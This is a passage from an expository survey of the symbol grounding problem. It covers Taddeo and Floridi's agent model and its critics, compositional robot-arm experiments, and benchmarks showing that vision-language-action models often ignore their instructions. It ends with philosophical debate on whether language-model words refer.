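The third row repeats the problem of the green toy. The specific agent has heard "vok" once, and for it the word has the same extension as "ta". The word would become general only after the agent also heard it during attacks by b and c. Taddeo and Floridi say that it does not matter for the game's success which of the three states the agent links the word to. That is true, but the two agents still mean different things by "vok".

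The last row shows that an agent cannot acquire a distinction by hearing a word for it. The general agent has one state for all three attacks, so it attaches "ta" to all three. Taddeo and Floridi concede that an agent's own levels of abstraction limit what it can mean, and they rely on evolution to find the right balance between general and specific symbols in the population. But evolution would not favor agents that make the distinction if hiding worked equally well against all three predators.

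They insist that this communication plays no part in grounding the symbols, because each agent has already grounded its own before it meets another. This protects the theory from the charge that meanings come from outside. But in their fifth requirement they called for communication "in order to ground the symbols" and avoid a private language. On their account, a FOTOC that never meets another agent still has grounded symbols, but nothing checks its use of them.

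### Sunflowers

Müller thinks the theory faces a dilemma. Taddeo and Floridi describe the first step in generating meaning as "teleologically free", meaning it serves no purpose. They cite sunflowers, which follow the sun through chemical changes in their cells, as an example of goal-oriented behaviour that needs no semantic resources. Müller asks what makes FOTOC different from a sunflower. If nothing counts as success for FOTOC, attaching "zib" to a state is just another physical process, and there is no reason to call "zib" a symbol. If something does count as success, FOTOC has a goal, and Floridi had objected to a built-in mark of success in Kismet and in Rosenstein and Cohen's robot.

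Müller was discussing the version in Floridi's 2011 book, which calls the agent's internal states "proto-meanings", where the 2007 paper had called them "meanings". The new word is more cautious, but Müller points out that the book soon slides from "proto-meaning" to "meaning".

The easiest fix would be to give FOTOC a goal, since Müller himself says that plants and protozoa have goals without semantics. The agents in the predator scenario already have to eat and stay alive. But Taddeo and Floridi would then have to withdraw their objection to CLARION, which also starts with goals and has to work out the rest.

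*Machines of Meaning* (2024) explicitly takes this approach. It defines grounding as a process in which an agent updates its model of the world by experiencing situations where a symbol is relevant. The agent's goals determine what is relevant, and those goals may be acquired by the agent or designed by someone.

Müller also doubts that the Z condition sets a problem worth solving. He separates the hard problem of explaining how meaning arises from the easy problem of reproducing what it does. He modelled this distinction on David Chalmers's distinction between explaining conscious experience and explaining the abilities that go with it, and he accepts that his hard problem may be ill-formed if Chalmers's is. He suspects that Floridi is not working on the easy problem, and cannot see why Floridi would take on the very hard one. Müller thinks nobody can build a system that generates meaningful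 symbols but has no goals, whether innate or external.

*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) keeps the more ambitious aim of producing meaning within an artificial agent without relying on human interpretation. It concludes that none of the earlier proposals had done this, and turns to the mechanisms of living organisms for a solution.

The two-machine agent has no results on the easy problem to compare with those of Steels's robots. Taddeo and Floridi call their model "implementable" and say a wall-following Lego robot has skills similar to FOTOC's. But they don't report implementing the two machines, and nobody seems to have done so since.

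### Symbols that cannot be wrong

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka considers the theory one of the best-developed attempts to solve the problem, but objects that its symbols cannot misrepresent anything. To misrepresent something is to represent it as other than it is, for example by calling a red brick "green".

Suppose FOTOC's wheels spin on a wet patch of floor. Machine 1 enters its state for turning left, although the robot is still going straight, and machine 2 produces "zib". If "zib" means the internal state, it is right, since machine 1 is in that state. It is also right if it means whatever interactions produce the state, since skidding on a wet floor is one of them. It could be wrong, as it naturally seems to be, if it meant the turn that FOTOC was trying to make. Taddeo and Floridi rule this out by leaving goals aside, and they say that even an action the agent performs incorrectly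 provides the meaning of its symbol.

This is the problem Christiansen and Chater raised about a network whose word for people might really mean "person or shadow". Taddeo and Floridi used this criticism against Harnad, but it applies at least as strongly to FOTOC, because Harnad could appeal to the consequences of eating a toadstool, while FOTOC's symbols have no consequences until it meets other agents.

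Bielecka also argues that symbols which cannot misrepresent are useless to the robot. Taddeo and Floridi's design lets machine 2 influence machine 1, but they never describe anything a lone FOTOC could do with "zib" that it couldn't do without it. Neither seems to have published a reply to Bielecka or Müller.

Mistakes do become possible once there are predators. An agent that hears the signal for hiding and opens its mouth instead may not survive, so there is a right and a wrong way to respond. But this standard depends on survival, which is a goal of the kind Müller said was necessary. It also applies only once the agents communicate, and Taddeo and Floridi hold that the symbol grounding problem has been solved before then.

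Rosenstein and Cohen's robot could make a mistake without a teacher or a predator. If its readings matched the start of the wall pattern but the obstacle was a curtain, it would predict a bump, and the switch would stay off. The mistake would concern only the robot's next sensor reading, which isn't enough to give the robot a word for walls. But its own sensor would have shown that the prediction was wrong, and nothing in FOTOC can show that a use of "zib" is wrong.

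## Present-day robots tested on new objects and new instructions

Taddeo and Floridi never built FOTOC, so nobody could test whether its symbols extend to anything new. A robot that acts on instructions is easier to test, because its movements show how it responds to a word. If it receives the command "grasp green" and reaches for a red block, the mistake is visible. Recent tests have also shown that a robot can carry out an instruction perfectly even when the words have no effect on what it does, a problem nobody anticipated in the dispute about Kismet.

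### Forty commands for coloured cubes

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) taught a neural network to connect commands like "move green left" with the movements of a robot arm. The arm handled 5-centimetre cubes in five colours. There were eight actions for each colour, making 40 commands: grasping the cube, moving it left, right, forwards or backwards, and putting it on a green, blue or yellow one. For each command, the researchers used an ordinary program to move the arm and recorded ten performances, with the cubes in different starting positions. They then trained the network on some of the commands and tested it on the rest.

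The system consists of several linked recurrent networks. One predicts the camera image, one the angles of the arm's joints, and one the words of the command. Another network links the image and the movement. The word network compresses each command into ten numbers, and training brings these closer to ten numbers that the linking network produces for the corresponding action. Commands for similar movements therefore tend to get similar numbers.

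Training minimises a quantity called free energy:

F = −E[ln p(X | z)] + D_KL[q(z | X) ‖ p(z)]

X is the recorded images, joint angles and words, and z is the network's hidden state. The first term is large when the network predicts the recordings badly. The second is large when the hidden state that explains a recording is far from the one the network predicted beforehand, which makes the network less likely to use a special state for every recording.

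To plan an action from a command alone, the system adjusts its hidden state over 50 rounds so that the words it predicts match the command. The images and joint angles it predicts along with those words are the plan. The system can also do the reverse and find the words for a recorded action.

The researchers measured how much each plan differed from a recording of the right action, rather than running the plans on the arm. Each plan took several minutes to compute, and with images of only 64 by 64 pixels, an error of one pixel could put the gripper several centimetres off. The cubes were in new positions in all the tests.

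| Commands used in training | Plan error, trained commands | Plan error, new commands | Right words, trained commands | Right words, new commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| 24 of 40 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 69.2% | 67.9% |
| 16 of 40 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| 12 of 30 | 0.035 | 0.089 | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 71.7% | 62.0% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 70.0% | 41.0% |

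The network found the right words for trained commands about 70% of the time whether it had learned three commands or 32, but its success on new commands rose from 41% to 71% as it learned more. The share of commands used in training also mattered. A network trained on 12 of 15 commands did better on the other three than a network trained on 12 of 30 did on the other 18. Every command came with ten recordings, so a network that learned more commands generally had more data as well, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

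### What recombination shows

To plan "move green left" without having encountered that command, the network has to use something it learned about green from commands like "grasp green" and something it learned about moving left from commands like "move red left". Each word must therefore contribute something of its own that the network can use in other sentences. If the network had treated each command as a single label for one routine, it could have learned 32 routines perfectly and still had no basis for planning the thirty-third.

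This also greatly reduces how much there is to learn. With five colour words and eight action phrases, a learner has 13 meanings to learn instead of 40 separate commands. With 100 of each, 200 meanings would cover 10,000 commands. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect the amount of experience required to grow with the number of meanings rather than the number of commands, but they have not yet tested this on a large vocabulary.

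They also found signs of separate meanings inside the network. When they plotted its codes for the commands, the actions formed a similar pattern for every colour, with stacking on one side, moving on the other and grasping in between. The new commands fell into the matching places. After training on fewer combinations, the pattern differed from colour to colour. When the network failed on a new command, it usually planned a competent movement but chose the wrong cube or action, so most of these failures came from trouble with the words rather than with controlling the arm.

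However, proper names can recombine too. Someone who understands "wash Fido" and "feed Rex" can understand "feed Fido", even though "Fido" names only one dog. Every green object the arm handled was a cube of the same size, so "green" could have meant "green cube". Like Kismet's "griyn", it would not be a proper name, but the experiment does not show that it would apply to a green ball. The evidence is better for the action phrases. When the network applies "move left" to a cube it has never learned to move left, the phrase passes a kind of new-object test.

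A later OIST experiment is better designed to test colour words. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, a simulated robot with wheels and an arm acts on objects of five shapes, each in six colours, so "green" has to apply to more than one shape. According to OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, the robot receives one reward for completing the task and another for curiosity. The researchers set out to test whether generalisation improves markedly as the number of combinations grows.

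### Robots with pretrained words

Vijayaraghavan says in OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* that the arm's network needs far less data and computing power than a large language model but makes more mistakes. Most developers of general-purpose robots instead use as much data as they can get to build vision-language-action models, the kind of system that Lee and colleagues tried to teach the words "my cup".

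A model of this kind usually starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text. Developers then train it on demonstrations, most of which come from people steering robots by remote control. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a leading example from the company Physical Intelligence. Training adjusts the model to increase

log π(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)

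averaged over the demonstrations. Here o stands for recent camera images and joint positions, C for the prompt, which includes the instruction, and a for the robot's next movements in the demonstration. The model becomes better at predicting what the demonstrator did next. About four of its five billion parameters come from a vision-language model, and a smaller network uses that model's activity to produce 50 steps of movement at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps before the model produces the next 50.

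The prompt can also include the speed and quality of the demonstration, so the model can learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them when asked for good work. Sometimes a separate image-generating model adds a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

The formula rewards accurate prediction however the model achieves it. If the images alone show what the demonstrator is about to do, the instruction does not improve the prediction, so the formula does not reward the model for using it.

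Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed them much more reliably than two of the company's earlier models. It also did better with unusual descriptions, such as "the fruit on the largest plate" or the object one would use to eat soup. Success rates often exceeded 90% for tasks in the training data and were between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The researchers acknowledge that with so much data, they cannot be sure which tasks are new. For example, no robot in their own data had loaded an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other sources.

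Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, avoided some of this uncertainty by giving each model a fixed set of simulated demonstrations. The single-arm set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, and the two-arm set has 6,833 of 57 tasks. In every scene the robot could plausibly do several things, so it cannot work out the task just by looking. Separate tests introduce new positions, new instances of familiar kinds of object, new combinations of familiar steps, and kinds of object that appear in none of the demonstrations.

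They also recorded when a robot completed one of the other available tasks instead. If S is the rate of completing the right task and D the rate of completing a wrong one, the language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D)

π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, performed best of the seven trained models. On two arms, the researchers also tried GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the demonstrations and controlled the arms through software commands.

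| What was new | π0.5, one arm: success | π0.5, one arm: L | π0.5, two arms: success | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the surrounding objects | 62.8% | 87.6% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Positions | 68.6% | 84.5% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| Instances of familiar kinds | 55.4% | 76.9% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| Combinations of steps | 46.7% | 81.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 18.6% | 52.4% |

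The rows cover different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, new positions and new instances generally lowered success. π0.5 passed the new-object test in the third row fairly often. The last row tests more than the extension of a learned word, because the demonstrations never connected the word with any object. That connection can only have come from the earlier training on images and text.

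In that row, the formula implies that π0.5 with one arm completed a wrong task in about a third of the trials, more often than it completed the right one. When only the surrounding objects changed, it completed a wrong task in about 9%. The robot could evidently still pick things up and put them down, but it often chose the wrong thing.

GPT-6.1-Sol had the reverse problem. With familiar kinds of object, it succeeded in 64.1% of pick-and-place tasks, but only 26.5% of tasks that required passing an object from one arm to the other and 13.1% of tasks that involved objects with moving parts, such as hinges. Its success rate did not fall when it was given new examples of familiar kinds of object, or new kinds altogether. The 52.4% success rate may partly reflect an easier mixture of tasks, but the model also never saw the demonstrations, so the objects in them gave it no advantage.

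### Salad dressing, soup and nonsense

The most widely used benchmark for these models is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks on which leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. They changed one aspect of the tasks at a time to find out what the high scores measured.

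In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the spot empty, the arm still closed its gripper there. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm fetched the dressing as usual.

When the object was moved, the arm tended to go to the object's old location. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

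These models seem to have learned a movement to a certain spot, triggered by the look of the scene alone. A robot that had learned a proper name for the bottle would have followed it to its new place, and one that had learned "salad dressing" as a general word would have left the soup alone.

A robot can pass the new-object test without having learned a general word. When Zhou and colleagues changed the colour, texture or size of the target, the models often still succeeded, as they should if they had a general word for it. But a robot that grasps whatever is in the usual spot would also succeed, so the experimenter also has to put an object there that the word does not name.

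In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in a larger group of models. Several succeeded much less often when the target moved, although extra objects in the scene hardly affected them, which on its own might suggest that they recognised the target. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one on one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero and the arm tended to go for the original object.

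### Following the words or repeating the task

A robot could fail to fetch the tomato sauce for several reasons, including that the bottle is hard to grip. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, therefore recorded which object the gripper touched and which task, if any, the robot completed. They wrote 50 new, feasible tasks for LIBERO scenes and gave them to models that had learned other tasks in the same scenes.

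| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the object from training | Completed the new task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

So the models mostly repeated what they had learned to do in that scene. When the named object had not appeared in the LIBERO training, π0.5 touched it only 20.7% of the time.

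The models could respond to the new instructions to some extent, but the object they had learned to pick up distracted them. When Fang and colleagues removed that object in one group of these tasks and kept the new instructions, average success doubled from 20% to 40%.

The most informative result comes from running LIBERO's original tasks without instructions. In three of its four task sets, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task.

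| Model | All four sets, with instructions | All four sets, without | LIBERO-Goal, with instructions | LIBERO-Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

The same models that can often ignore the instruction elsewhere depend on it almost completely in LIBERO-Goal. They can use words to choose between actions, and they learned to do so where the training required it.

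Another benchmark shares LIBERO's weakness. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model given no instructions in training or testing succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model given instructions.

### Which tests are about the word?

Some of these changes test what a word applies to, while others mainly test the robot's vision or dexterity. They compare as follows for the instruction "pick up the salad dressing".

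| What the experimenter changes | Correct response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A bottle of dressing that looks different | Pick it up | The new-object test |
| Soup in place of the dressing | Leave it | Whether the word excludes anything |
| The same bottle in a new place | Pick it up | Whether the robot responds to the object or its location |
| "Pick up the soup", with both in view | Pick up the soup | Whether the words affect the choice |
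| The camera angle or the arm's starting position | Pick up the dressing | Vision and motor control |

The changed-object test, in which the target is altered so that the word no longer applies to it, is missing. Zhou and colleagues changed the target's appearance only in ways that left the instruction true. LIBERO would make the test easy to run, because some of its instructions mention a "black bowl". An experimenter could turn the training bowl white, put a different black bowl elsewhere on the table, and see which one the robot picks up. A model that has attached the phrase to the original bowl, or to its usual place, would pick up the white one.

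Some of the worst failures come from the changes in the last row of the table. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. These are serious faults in a robot, but they are weak evidence about how it interprets the word "bowl".

Even a test on truly new objects can measure a robot's dexterity rather than how general its words are. *τ* (2026) describes a model with touch sensing that wiped a whiteboard with a familiar eraser in 95% of trials and with two unfamiliar ones in 90%. It inserted a familiar USB drive in 40% of trials and two unfamiliar ones in 25% and 35%. There is no reason to think that its word for erasers was more general than its word for USB drives. Inserting a drive is harder than wiping with an eraser, and small differences in the object's shape matter more.

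Researchers have several ways to reduce this problem. Fang and colleagues counted touching the right object separately from completing the task. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each model with its own score under normal conditions, so that a generally clumsy robot does not seem especially bad with new objects. *LA4VLA* (2026) tests short commands, such as moving an object to the left, where the correct direction is easy to measure. It keeps the instruction the same but removes or changes the image, to see whether the movement follows the words or the picture.

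### Repairs

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes. Its overall score on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from camera angles, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with altered object layouts rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. A later system, *ΔWAM* (2026), reached 87.8% overall, only 2.1 points above π0.5, and 91.2% on changes to the instructions. Large rearrangements of objects and new viewpoints remained a problem.

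The scores for changed instructions are weaker evidence than they seem. This part of the benchmark rewords the instruction but keeps the task the same, so a robot that ignores the words can do well. OpenVLA-OFT scored about 80% on this part, even though its behavior barely changed when Fei and colleagues named a different object.

The repair that Fang and colleagues propose acts on the words directly. Their software calculates one movement from the image and the instruction and another from the image alone. It treats the difference between them as the effect of the words, and exaggerates it:

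a = a_image + ω (a_image+words − a_image)

Setting ω = 1 gives the model's ordinary movement. In an invented example, the dressing is on the right, the soup is on the left, and the robot is told to get the soup. From the image alone, the model would move the arm 10 centimetres to the right. With the instruction, it would move the arm 4 centimetres to the right, which is still the wrong way. With ω = 2, the movement is 10 + 2 × (4 − 10) = −2, or 2 centimetres to the left.

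With a separately trained image-only network, the method raised π0.5's rate of touching the named object from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. On a real robot, the success rate rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The method can amplify a word's existing effect on the robot's movement, so it cannot help when the word has no effect.

π0.7 overcame a stronger version of the conflict without this step. Its training data included many demonstrations of clearing a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. It also managed to take food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite journey, but for this it needed the generated pictures of the intended result. In that case, part of the credit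 for understanding the instruction belongs to the image-generating model.

### What makes the difference?

Pretraining on images and text seems to decide how well a robot handles kinds of object that were not in its demonstrations. In Wilcox and colleagues' tests with two arms, π0.5 was better overall, but GR00T-N1.6 did best of the trained models on new kinds of object, with 26.1%. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this may be because GR00T-N1.6 kept its pretrained vision-language network unchanged while it learned from the demonstrations. The result for GPT-6.1-Sol also suggests that pretraining matters. These results don't settle whether words learned in pretraining are grounded.

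Pretraining on other robots' movements has a less consistent effect. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a model of the same design that lacked this training. π0 did better with one arm, averaging 31.7% against 22.8%, but slightly worse with two, at 29.6% against 30.4%.

Neither kind of pretraining ensures that a robot will use the words it receives. π0.5 had both, and after training on LIBERO it still repeated familiar tasks when instructed to do something else. It depended on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal because the same scene came with different instructions, each requiring a different action. The OIST arm's training was similar, since each colour appeared with several actions and each action with several colours. A robot learns separate meanings from the variety of combinations in its training, and held-out combinations test whether it has learned them.

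The evidence on whether varied instances help is less direct. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of their data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth. The first did substantially worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. This experiment tested the variety of tasks, not the number of different cups or toys. None of these experiments changed the number of instances alone, so the best argument for showing a robot several green toys is still the Bayesian one, that if a second toy has the same label, the label can't be a proper name.

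To teach a robot the word "green", a trainer would need several green toys. She would also have to put a green toy beside a red one, and ask sometimes for the green and sometimes for the red. If each green toy were alone on the table when she asked for it, the robot could learn to pick up whatever was there, regardless of the word.

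## Robots that take their words from language models

Many current robots have learned from human text and captioned images before their first demonstration, so the trainer might not have to teach them "green". Suppose the demonstrations for one such robot include red, blue and yellow blocks but nothing green. Someone then puts a green block and a red one on the table and asks for the green one. The robot brings it, even when the blocks swap places, and brings the red block when asked for that instead. It has passed the new-object test, and the changes of place and request show that it was responding to the word.

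The robot has also broken the Z condition's ban on imported meanings, more clearly than Kismet did. Kismet had one teacher, who supplied a sound and a toy, while this robot's "green" comes from a vast number of people who wrote the word under pictures of green things or in sentences about grass and frogs. Philosophers disagree about whether such a word can still be the robot's own.

### Five kinds of grounding

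Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think it can. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first circulated in 2023, is about large language models that learn from text alone. Such a model turns each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and learns to predict what comes next in a text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Harnad's worry about the dictionary seems to apply to these models too, because the vectors relate words only to other words.

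Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways. It has never come across a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

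Mollo and Millière reply that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things. For the word "green", they would be as follows.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "green" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Green things |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory and motor states, such as those that come from seeing grass |
| Relational | Other words, such as "colour" and "blue" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "green" |
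| Epistemic | Stored facts, such as an entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Linking "green" to a stored image of grass helps only if the image is already about grass. They object to Harnad's icons and learned features for the same reason.

To separate reference from the senses, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "green" with sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but it would still be learning from other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does.

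### Information and selection

The 2026 journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for reference. The system's internal state must carry information about the thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Information alone is not enough, because a state that only carries information, as smoke does about fire, cannot be mistaken. Neurons that evolution selected for detecting edges can be mistaken, because they sometimes respond when there is no edge.

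Language models get their information through people. Someone sees a green frog and writes about it, and the model learns from the text. Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people know about enriched uranium. Few people have ever been near any, but their word for it still refers to it.

Text preserves a good deal about colour. Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few colour words with their codes in the red-green-blue system, where pure red is 255, 0, 0, and then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, an early large model that had learned only from text, did well. Web pages contain tables of such codes, so its training text may have included some of the answers.

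But knowing how similar the colours are to one another is not enough to tell which colour each word names. Suppose a model has learned only that red, yellow, green and blue form a ring, with each colour next to the two it most resembles. There are 24 ways to match the four words with the four colours, and eight of them preserve the order of the ring. Among those eight, "green" is matched with each of the four colours twice. A larger and less regular set of colours would leave fewer possible matches, but Mollo and Millière accept that structure alone cannot fix reference.

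They rely instead on selection, and their main example is the further training that developers give most chatbots. People rank a language model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to score better on those predictions. A model that calls emeralds red will score badly, so the adjustments favour internal states that help it give true answers. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

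They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their example is a network trained only on written records of Othello games, which developed internal states that tracked the positions on the board, presumably because these helped it predict legal moves.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that the ranking procedure compares answers with what the raters prefer rather than directly with the world. If the raters share a false belief, training will favour states that repeat it. Mollo and Millière could reply that parents also correct a child according to their own beliefs, and the child's "green" still refers to green things. This is a good reply, but it means accepting that the standard of correctness comes from people, which is what Taddeo and Floridi objected to in CLARION's rewards.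 Mollo and Millière are willing to accept this. They want to know whether a model's states have meaning of their own, and they think a state that people helped to produce can have meaning without people interpreting it.

Mollo and Millière's conditions may also be too easy to meet. Under their 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune the states of simple automatic controllers to guide successful behaviour. The engineer chose her light meter's band because light in that band carries information about green, so the meter raises the same difficulty. Mollo and Millière might accept that the meter's signal refers to green things. They claim only that a state can be about something, and explicitly not that the system understands it. Reference in this sense would then be a much smaller achievement than the one Harnad asked about.

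### Which training gave the robot "green"?

What we should conclude about the block-fetching robot depends on how its makers built it. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody adjusted the language model based on whether the robot succeeded. Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. If the block-fetching robot worked this way, its word "green" would refer to green things only because of the language model's earlier training.

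Mollo and Millière are more sceptical of CLIP, the image-and-text network to which Cohen and colleagues added a word for one particular skirt. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and they find no standard in this training beyond a correct match. On their view, a robot could use CLIP to find the green block every time without its word referring to anything. This is hard to accept, since a "green frog" caption is usually a bad match for a photograph of a brown frog because the caption is false. The difference between learning to match true captions and learning to give answers that people rank as true seems too small to decide whether a word refers.

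In their 2026 summary, Mollo and Millière treat recent robots differently. Google's Gemini Robotics models and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from images, language and movements together. This training selects at least some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. Even so, π0.7 learns by predicting what a demonstrator did next, so success affects its training only to the extent that demonstrators succeeded or the data marked their failures.

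The green block raises a further difficulty. None of the demonstrations included anything green, so they cannot have selected a state for carrying information about green in particular. They may have selected a more general process that finds whatever matches a colour word, in which case that process performs the same function when it finds the green block. Otherwise, the robot's state for green comes only from the captions and text, and its experience with blocks has contributed nothing to the meaning of the word.

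### Floridi's two routes

Twenty years after Floridi's review with Taddeo, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults books or other sources and interprets them, while on the other route a person prompts a model and interprets its output.

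Let h be the person's situation, including the question. P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that people read in the model's output. The output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so every claim in the output must also be available by the human route. Floridi and colleagues use the question of what photosynthesis needs. The human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water.

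| Output | Is it sound? |
|---|---|
| Light and carbon dioxide | Yes, although it is incomplete |
| Light, carbon dioxide and soil | No, because soil is not in the human set |
| A refusal to answer | Yes, because the empty set is part of every set |

This tests reliability, but the argument about grounding depends on another arrow, x: H → W, which stands for experience and runs from human situations, H, to possible states of the world, W. A person who is unsure about the colour of snow can look at some. The route through the language model never includes this arrow. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model works on text whose words people have already grounded, and a person supplies the meaning again at the end. The model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't learn that this is true.

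The notation expresses this conclusion but doesn't prove it. The arrow x starts from human situations, so no machine could have it, whatever its abilities. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the arrow's role is mainly conceptual. Someone else could draw a similar arrow from the robot's states to the world. For example, when the robot's camera registers green light from the block on the left, that state rules out the block being red, at least in normal lighting.

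They would not accept the new arrow. They argue that even a robot's sensor data belong to C, the content that the models work on. But they define C as content that people have written, and nobody wrote the images that reach the robot's camera as it moves towards the block. Their other reason is that robots process representations, whereas people experience the world. Floridi did not require such experience in 2007, when FOTOC's machine 2 assigned symbols without any contact with the laboratory. If "zib" can be grounded at second hand, the use of a camera does not disqualify "green", though the captions still might.

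Floridi and colleagues also require speakers to be answerable for what they say. A person who asserts that snow is white can be asked for reasons and held responsible for the claim, but responsibility for what a language model says stays with the people who make and use it. Adults and present-day robots do differ in this way, but it is less clear that reference depends on being answerable, because nobody holds a two-year-old responsible for her assertions, and her "green" can still be true of a frog.

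### A link inside the models

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside models for connections between words and scenes. They used one set of tokens for the surroundings and another for what people say, so a model could not succeed just by repeating a token from the scene. They measured how unexpected a word was to the model by its surprisal,

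s = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gives to the word. In an invented example, a model gives "green" a probability of 0.05 when the scene contains a red toy and 0.40 when it contains a green one. The surprisal falls from 4.3 bits to 1.3, so the matching scene has made the word much easier to predict.

According to Floridi and colleagues' summary, matching scenes lowered surprisal by more than the words' co-occurrence with the scenes would predict. Wu and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the models' middle layers, where components called attention heads gathered information about the scene and passed it to the point where the model predicts the word. Disabling some of these heads made the words harder to predict, which is evidence that the models were using the connection. The same thing happened in dialogues with images, and in both Transformers and state-space models.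 It did not happen in one-directional LSTMs, an older design, so the connection depends on the learner's structure as well as its data.

Floridi and colleagues reply that such a model has only connected two sets of representations. Their case is strong when the "scene" is itself a string of tokens, because the model then receives only tokens, but it is weaker for a robot whose camera is pointing at the block. For Mollo and Millière, the experiment shows that the information affects the output, but not that training selected the information for a function beyond predicting words. They had the same doubt about CLIP.

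Researchers could test the block-fetching robot in a similar way, by finding and disabling the components that carry the block's colour from the image, then checking whether the arm still goes to the green block. If it doesn't, that would show how the robot connects the word with the colour, but not whether the meaning is its own.

### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad still holds that symbol grounding requires contact with the world. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He suggests that language at the scale used to train it has helpful regularities of its own, which partly make up for the model's lack of direct sensorimotor grounding.

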